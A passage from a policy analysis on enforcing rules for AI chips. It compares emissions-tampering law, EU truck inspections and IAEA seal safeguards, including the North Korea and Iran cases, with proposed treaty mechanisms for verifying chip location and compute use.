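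EPA lawyers disagreed in an internal memo. They pointed to several ways the law requires the software to be maintained, and argued that Congress wanted vehicles to meet the standards in everyday use as well as on the day of sale. This seems the better reading of the Act's purpose, but courts usually resolve real doubt about the wording of a criminal law in the defendant's favor. The appeals court had not ruled when CBS News published its report.

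Politics may also have played a part. In November 2025 President Trump pardoned Troy Lake, a Wyoming mechanic who had served seven months in prison for disabling emission controls on diesel trucks. CBS News reports that after the pardon a senior Justice Department official began asking prosecutors to justify their pending cases. Blanche's order could affect more than a dozen pending cases and over 20 investigations. It has already helped at least one company whose case was over, Rudy's Performance Parts. In March 2026 a court ended the company's probation and cancelled its unpaid criminal fines. Its law firm, Sidley (2026), says the government did not oppose the request.

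The decision weakens deterrence most among small sellers. A company that might pay only 83 cents a product in civil penalties has little reason to fear them, but before the decision its owner also had to worry about prison. Some risk remains, because a policy of not prosecuting does not change the statute. The usual time limit for federal crimes is five years, so a new administration in 2029 could in principle charge someone for a sale made in 2026.

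A law on AI chips could easily repeat the drafting problem. A rule that a chip must have a security mechanism when it leaves the United States does not clearly require anyone to keep the mechanism working afterwards. An operator that disabled it a year later could make the same argument as Coiteux. Commerce should therefore specify who must maintain the mechanism and for how long, and any criminal penalty should refer expressly to that duty. Careful wording would not protect the law from a change of policy, though. The EU's system is less vulnerable to such a change because 27 countries enforce it and no single official can order all of them to stop.

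### What AI chip law could borrow

Tool sellers are the most promising target. A chip law worded like Section 203 would cover some products that the copyright law on digital locks might miss, because defeating the control need only be one of a product's principal effects, not its primary purpose. A firmware tool that made chips run faster and also disabled their location checks would be covered even if most customers bought it for speed. Congress would also have to say whether a website that hosts the seller's advertisement is liable. If the law doesn't say, the eBay ruling suggests that the website will not be.

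The EU's ban on having a manipulation device in the vehicle would be harder to apply to AI chips. An officer who finds such a device in a truck cab can be fairly sure what it is for. But data centres have many legitimate tools for changing firmware, and security researchers may need tools made for tampering. A ban on possessing chip-tampering tools would need exceptions for both, and would then add little to a ban on selling them.

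The threat of losing a licence works well against hauliers because they need the licence every day. Most countries do not require a licence to run a data centre, so the closest substitutes are export authorisations and a supplier's willingness to sell, which matter only to a company that wants more chips. A country that hosts many AI data centres could create a stronger sanction by licensing large clusters and withdrawing the licence from operators that tamper. It could also require each operator to name a responsible manager, as hauliers must. The site manager in Kuala Lumpur might be more careful about what he told an auditor if a false answer could bar him from running any other licensed site.

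Fines per device would not work as well for AI hardware. A penalty of $4,527 may exceed what a seller earns on a device for a pickup truck, but it is only 1.5 per cent of the price of a $300,000 AI server.

### Public roads and private buildings

Trucks have to use public roads, where the police can stop them, whereas servers sit in private buildings. The tachograph figures suggest that private buildings are less of an obstacle to inspection than they seem. Nearly half of the working days that EU officers checked in 2021 and 2022 were from visits to companies' premises. Officers found 3.81 offences per 100 days checked there, compared with 2.11 at the roadside. Part of the difference may be due to how they choose companies. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)405* (2024) describes a risk rating that shows officers which hauliers have broken the rules before. Still, the Commission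 concluded that visits to premises were more efficient than roadside checks.

National borders are the greater obstacle to inspection. A French officer can enter a French haulier's office under French law, but a BIS officer needs consent to enter a building in Malaysia.

Truck inspectors also have more time to catch an offender. EU officers checked 3.56 million vehicles at the roadside in two years. If about six million vehicles still have tachographs, as in 2010, that is roughly three checks a year for every ten vehicles. A truck with a 30 per cent chance of a check each year has an 83 per cent chance of at least one check in five years (1 − 0.7⁵). A haulier who manipulates a tachograph has to keep driving where inspectors can stop the truck to profit from it, while someone who diverts a server has to escape notice only until it has left the country. If that takes a month, the same rate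 of inspection gives less than a 3 per cent chance of a check before the server is gone.

Visiting every site more often would therefore be an expensive way to stop diversion. It would be better to get an inspector to the right building within a few days of the first missed replies, and only the host country's own officers can be sure of doing that.

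## Nuclear seals and proposed treaties on AI chips

The host country's own officers cannot be relied on to stop tampering that their government ordered. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has faced this problem for decades. Almost every country without nuclear weapons has promised in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to make them. Each must also accept "safeguards", the accounts, inspections and monitoring that the IAEA uses to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Because the state controls the buildings and the guards, the IAEA can try to detect tampering but cannot prevent it.

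### How inspectors examine a seal

The IAEA's traditional metal seal is a two-part button about two centimetres across. An inspector passes a wire around a door handle or through a lid, knots the ends inside the button and snaps on the cap. *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises*, by the anthropologist Weichselbraun, puts the cost at up to $40 a seal, of which only $3 is for materials and most of the rest is for administration. Before issuing a seal, technicians drop hot solder inside the cap, scratch it by hand and photograph the scratches. A forger could copy the serial number on the outside, but the scratches are hidden under the cap. When an inspector brings the seal back, sometimes after three years, technicians cut it open, compare the scratches with the photograph and check the knot.

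Technicians give each fault in a seal a code. A clumsy knot may not matter, but a slip knot makes the seal "unverified", because somebody could have untied and retied it. The inspector then looks up what the seal was protecting. If it was a box of the IAEA's own equipment, resetting the equipment may be enough. If it was a large amount of nuclear material, she can watch surveillance recordings and ask the operator whether someone hit the seal by accident. She may also have to return urgently to recount the material. She is trying to restore "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken account of where the material has been since the last measurement.

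Inspectors protect the cameras with the same kind of seal, according to the IAEA's *Small device big effect*. The IAEA says that with a newer type, an inspector can use a special reader to detect tampering on the spot, without sending the seal back to Vienna.

IAEA technicians consider the metal seal robust because nobody has defeated one in more than forty years. But an expert quoted by Weichselbraun points out that a seal counts as defeated only if nobody detects the tampering. A chip that passes every location check could likewise have been tampered with undetected.

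### From the inspector to the Security Council

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, an inspector who finds non-compliance reports it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. If the Board agrees with the finding, it calls on the state to correct the non-compliance and reports the matter to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board can also suspend the IAEA's assistance and ask for the return of equipment. The Security Council decides whether to impose binding sanctions, which need nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member.

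The Statute says the Board "shall" report non-compliance but sets no deadline. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) notes that the Board found Iran non-compliant in June 2025 and put off reporting it three times, until September 2026.

Under the standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA's Board may report a state if it finds that the agency cannot verify that no diversion has occurred. The Board does not need proof that the state took anything. The 2026 texts of the Chip Security Act use a similar trigger, the failure of a mechanism to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country. Destroying the evidence therefore does not clear a suspect under either rule.

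A state can usually take a dispute over the meaning of its agreement to arbitration, but the standard agreement excludes disputes about a Board finding of this kind. A state that says a seal broke by accident must therefore persuade other governments, some of them its rivals or allies, rather than a court.

### North Korea cuts the seals

In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its nuclear complex at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. The IAEA used seals and cameras to monitor the freeze, including at a pond that held about 8,000 spent fuel rods. The rods contained enough plutonium for several bombs.

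The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret uranium programme and stopped oil shipments. North Korea asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras. When the IAEA proposed talks instead, North Korean workers began cutting the seals and disabling the cameras on 21 December. North Korea expelled the last inspectors on 31 December and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty ten days later.

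North Korea had cut those seals openly, so nobody had to examine them under a microscope. The IAEA could say when its monitoring had ended and what had been in the pond, but it could no longer know what happened to the rods, which North Korea later claimed to have reprocessed for plutonium.

The Board reported the case to the Security Council on 12 February 2003 with no votes against. The Council discussed it in April but imposed no measures. It did not adopt broad sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea had tested a nuclear bomb and almost four years after the seals had alerted other governments.

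### Iran's seals and cameras

Iran removed IAEA seals three times between 2004 and 2006, and the reactions differed widely. In 2004 it removed seals from centrifuge equipment, and the IAEA said it could no longer monitor that equipment effectively, but there was little outcry. In August 2005 it removed seals from a uranium plant at Isfahan after giving notice. The IAEA could still monitor the plant, but its Board held an emergency meeting and found Iran non-compliant a month later. The Board referred Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, after a third removal.

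Weichselbraun attributes the difference to a deal Iran made with Britain, France and Germany in November 2004. Iran had agreed to suspend the work and accept seals as a sign of good faith, so removing them looked like breaking a promise. Whether tampering looks like a broken promise is a poor measure of how serious it is, because the IAEA lost more knowledge from the 2004 removal. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by stating in advance which broken checks count as breaches and how quickly a state must repair them.

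The cameras that Iran removed in June 2022 also went beyond its ordinary safeguards agreement. Iran had accepted them under its 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers, which the United States left in 2018. After the Board criticised Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites, Iran took down 27 cameras and left about 40 that the agreement required. The IAEA could still check Iran's declared uranium, but it could no longer know how many centrifuges Iran was making. Putting the cameras back would not show what Iran had made while they were gone. The Board passed another critical resolution in November 2022 but did not refer Iran to the Security Council.

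### Inspections in Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran non-compliant over the unexplained uranium traces. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined in. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran suspended cooperation later that month under a law its parliament had passed, citing the IAEA's failure to condemn the attacks. Iran has since allowed some visits to undamaged sites, but none to the bombed sites. A second war began in February 2026.

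According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the IAEA estimates that before the 2025 attacks Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. The IAEA believes more than 200 kg remains at one site but cannot check, and it does not know exactly where one enrichment plant is. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) says Iran declared this plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit it the next day, when the bombing started.

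By November 2026 the IAEA could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. This is not evidence that Iran did so. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

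The Board voted on 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. Russia and China, which both have vetoes in the Council, voted against. The analyst Ali Vaez calls the referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The 2006 referral had led to a series of sanctions. These lapsed under the 2015 deal but returned in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Board's procedure was much the same in 2006 and 2026, but the effect of each referral depended on whether Russia and China would support sanctions.

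### Three proposals for AI chips

No treaty requires inspections of AI chips, but researchers have suggested how one might work. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that an international body oversee chips with a built-in monitor in a sealed enclosure. Petrie and colleagues proposed this design. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists ways for governments to check on each other. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use.

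| Proposal | Who would inspect | What would count as a breach | How to settle a disputed attestation | Sanction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aarne and Petrie | An international body, member states or both | Altering or diverting protected chips, or secretly stockpiling unprotected ones | Compare two processors made by rival blocs | Retaliation |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Inspectors from other countries | Moving declared chips, or a training run above the agreed limit | Inspect the site, or run part of the work again | Outside its scope |
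| Ansari | A treaty body modelled on the IAEA | Whatever the treaty prohibits, including attacks on a state's own chips | Inspect the chips and compare them with a register | Export controls or remote shutdown |

Under Aarne and Petrie's plan, inspectors would start at the factories, with perhaps one person on site from each major bloc. They would test about one finished device in a thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised chips into production, the chance of testing at least one would be

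1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

For 100 compromised chips, the chance of detection falls to about 10 per cent. Sampling would therefore work fairly well against a state that wanted a large secret cluster, but it would do little to stop one from stealing a powerful model, which might take only a single compromised device.

Under the same plan, two blocs that distrust each other could each supply one security processor for every device, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. But a locked device does not show which processor was wrong, and a bloc might cause mismatches on purpose to shut down its rival's chips, so someone would still have to investigate and assign blame. The plan relies on retaliation to deter any attack that inspectors detect. Lawyers would want the treaty to state who may retaliate, on what evidence and for how long.

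The catalogue includes a better way to test a disputed compute record. A data centre would declare what its chips had done, and the other side would rerun part of the declared work and compare the results. The data centre would pass if the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run. In a year, 10,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of peak speed can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. If the treaty limit were 10²⁵, inspectors would have to account for at least 92 per cent of those operations. If ten such data centres could share one training run over the internet, the figure would rise to more than 99 per cent.

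Both governments would have to trust the computers that repeated the work, which the catalogue calls "a tall order". It states that it deals with verification and not enforcement, so it does not settle what would happen to a state that failed verification.

Ansari discusses enforcement, including renewable operating licences like those CNAS proposed. But importing countries would object to letting the United States and its allies switch off their chips. Several governments could share that power, though nobody has designed such a system in detail. Ansari rates mechanisms and scenarios but does not set out a procedure for deciding whether a state has breached a treaty. The mechanisms that a treaty would need most are the least ready, and could take six to eight years or more to develop and deploy widely.

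Some proposals borrow sanctions from domestic law. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025), for example, mentions seizing illicit chips and fining data centres. A government can do both to a company on its own territory, but an international body cannot seize chips from a military base if the state that owns it refuses entry.

### How well the nuclear comparison works

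Advanced chips, like nuclear material, are physical goods that inspectors can count, and both come from a small number of expensive facilities. Ansari reports that as of 2023 fewer than two dozen factories made chips below 14 nanometres, a measure of how advanced the manufacturing is. Inspectors could start at these factories without any new technology.

Sealing racks rather than individual chips would greatly reduce the number of seals to check. A modern rack can hold 72 chips, so a million chips in such racks would need only about 14,000 seals. That is half the roughly 27,900 seals that IAEA inspectors verified in 2021, according to the agency. The IAEA's core group has about 275 inspectors, or one for roughly every 100 seals verified that year. At that rate, checking a million individually sealed chips once a year would take about 10,000 inspectors.

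Frequent repairs are a bigger problem. Spent fuel can stay in a pond for years, but data-centre technicians often have to replace faulty parts. If 5 per cent of the million chips failed each year (an invented rate), technicians would make 50,000 replacements and might break a rack seal each time. A rule like the one for broken tachograph seals would partly solve this, as long as the person replacing the seal did not work for the state under inspection.

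Site visits look more manageable. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports more than 3,000 inspections and similar activities at over 1,300 sites that year, an average of two to three per site. An AI inspectorate could probably inspect the largest data centres about as often, if states declared them all.

Finding undeclared sites would be harder. The Board's 2025 finding against Iran began with traces of uranium, which inspectors can detect years after the material has gone. Chips leave no such traces and do not set off radiation detectors at borders. A running data centre uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat, but so do many lawful businesses.

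Commercial secrecy is less of an obstacle to counting chips than to checking what they do. An inspector can count racks without learning how a company trains its models, but repeating the training to check it could reveal the company's methods. Inspecting a chip also reveals less about its use than inspecting nuclear material does. Uranium enriched to 60 per cent is itself a warning sign, while the same chip can forecast the weather or train a forbidden model.

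The nuclear model therefore suits a treaty on the location of chips much better than one on their use. Even a treaty on location could become harder to enforce if more countries learn to make advanced chips. Ansari sketches scenarios in which today's concentration of chip manufacturing loses much of its value for enforcement by about 2032 or 2036.

### State responsibility and private crime

A treaty would have to separate tampering for which a state is responsible from tampering for which it is not. If Malaysia had joined such a treaty and a Malaysian ministry ordered the engineer in Kuala Lumpur to alter the forty servers, international law would treat the alteration as Malaysia's own act. Under the rules that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for what its officials do, and for what private people do on its instructions or under its direction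 or control.

Under international law, a state that breaches a treaty must stop the breach and make good the damage. If it refuses, an injured state may take countermeasures by temporarily suspending some of its own obligations to the offender. These must be proportionate and may not involve force. Countermeasures would matter a great deal in a treaty between the United States and China, because each could veto any Security Council sanctions against itself. The United States could threaten to stop chip sales, but China would need a different form of pressure, such as restricting rare earth exports.

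If the company had ordered the alteration for its own profit, the alteration would not normally count as Malaysia's act. Malaysia would be responsible only if it had failed in a duty of its own. The treaty could create such a duty, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does by requiring each member to pass criminal laws against private conduct that the convention forbids to states, and to apply those laws to its citizens abroad.

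An equivalent clause for AI chips could require every member to punish anyone who disables or spoofs a security mechanism to mislead a verifier. Malaysian police could then search the data centre under their own law. A foreign prosecutor seeking the engineer's extradition could also show much more easily that the act was a crime in both countries. The treaty could add a duty to prosecute suspects or extradite them. None of this would help if the ministry had ordered the tampering, because the Malaysian prosecutor would work for the same government.

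A government could also blame an innocent engineer, and attestation records would not show who gave him his orders. The International Court of Justice faced a similar problem in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, when it held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged two British warships. The court let Britain rely more heavily on circumstantial evidence because Albania alone controlled the area, though it did not presume that Albania knew about the mines just because they were in its waters.

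An AI treaty could reduce the need for such evidence by requiring a state to account for missing chips within a set period, such as 30 days. A state that failed to do so would breach the treaty, regardless of who had taken the chips. This would give the state a strong reason to investigate smugglers, but the rule would need an exception for chips lost in disasters or attacks.

Iran's case shows how difficult that exception would be to write. International law excuses a state if an outside event it cannot resist makes compliance materially impossible. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, says safe access to the bombed sites is "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association. In Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), he argues that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect. The United States and its European allies reply that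 the IAEA sees no technical obstacle to a visit, as Murphy reported.

Iran's excuse is strongest for collapsed buildings and weakest for information it could send by letter, such as what it knows about its uranium. The law its parliament passed is no excuse, because a state cannot use its own legislation to justify breaking a treaty. The attacks also do not explain the uranium traces that led to the finding of 12 June 2025. But Iran's concern about safety is real, since Israel attacked the day after Iran declared a new plant.

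A register of data centres could also serve as a list of targets. India and Pakistan dealt with a similar risk in 1988 by agreeing not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they exchange lists of those facilities every January. States would probably be more willing to declare their AI data centres if a chip treaty prohibited attacks on them.
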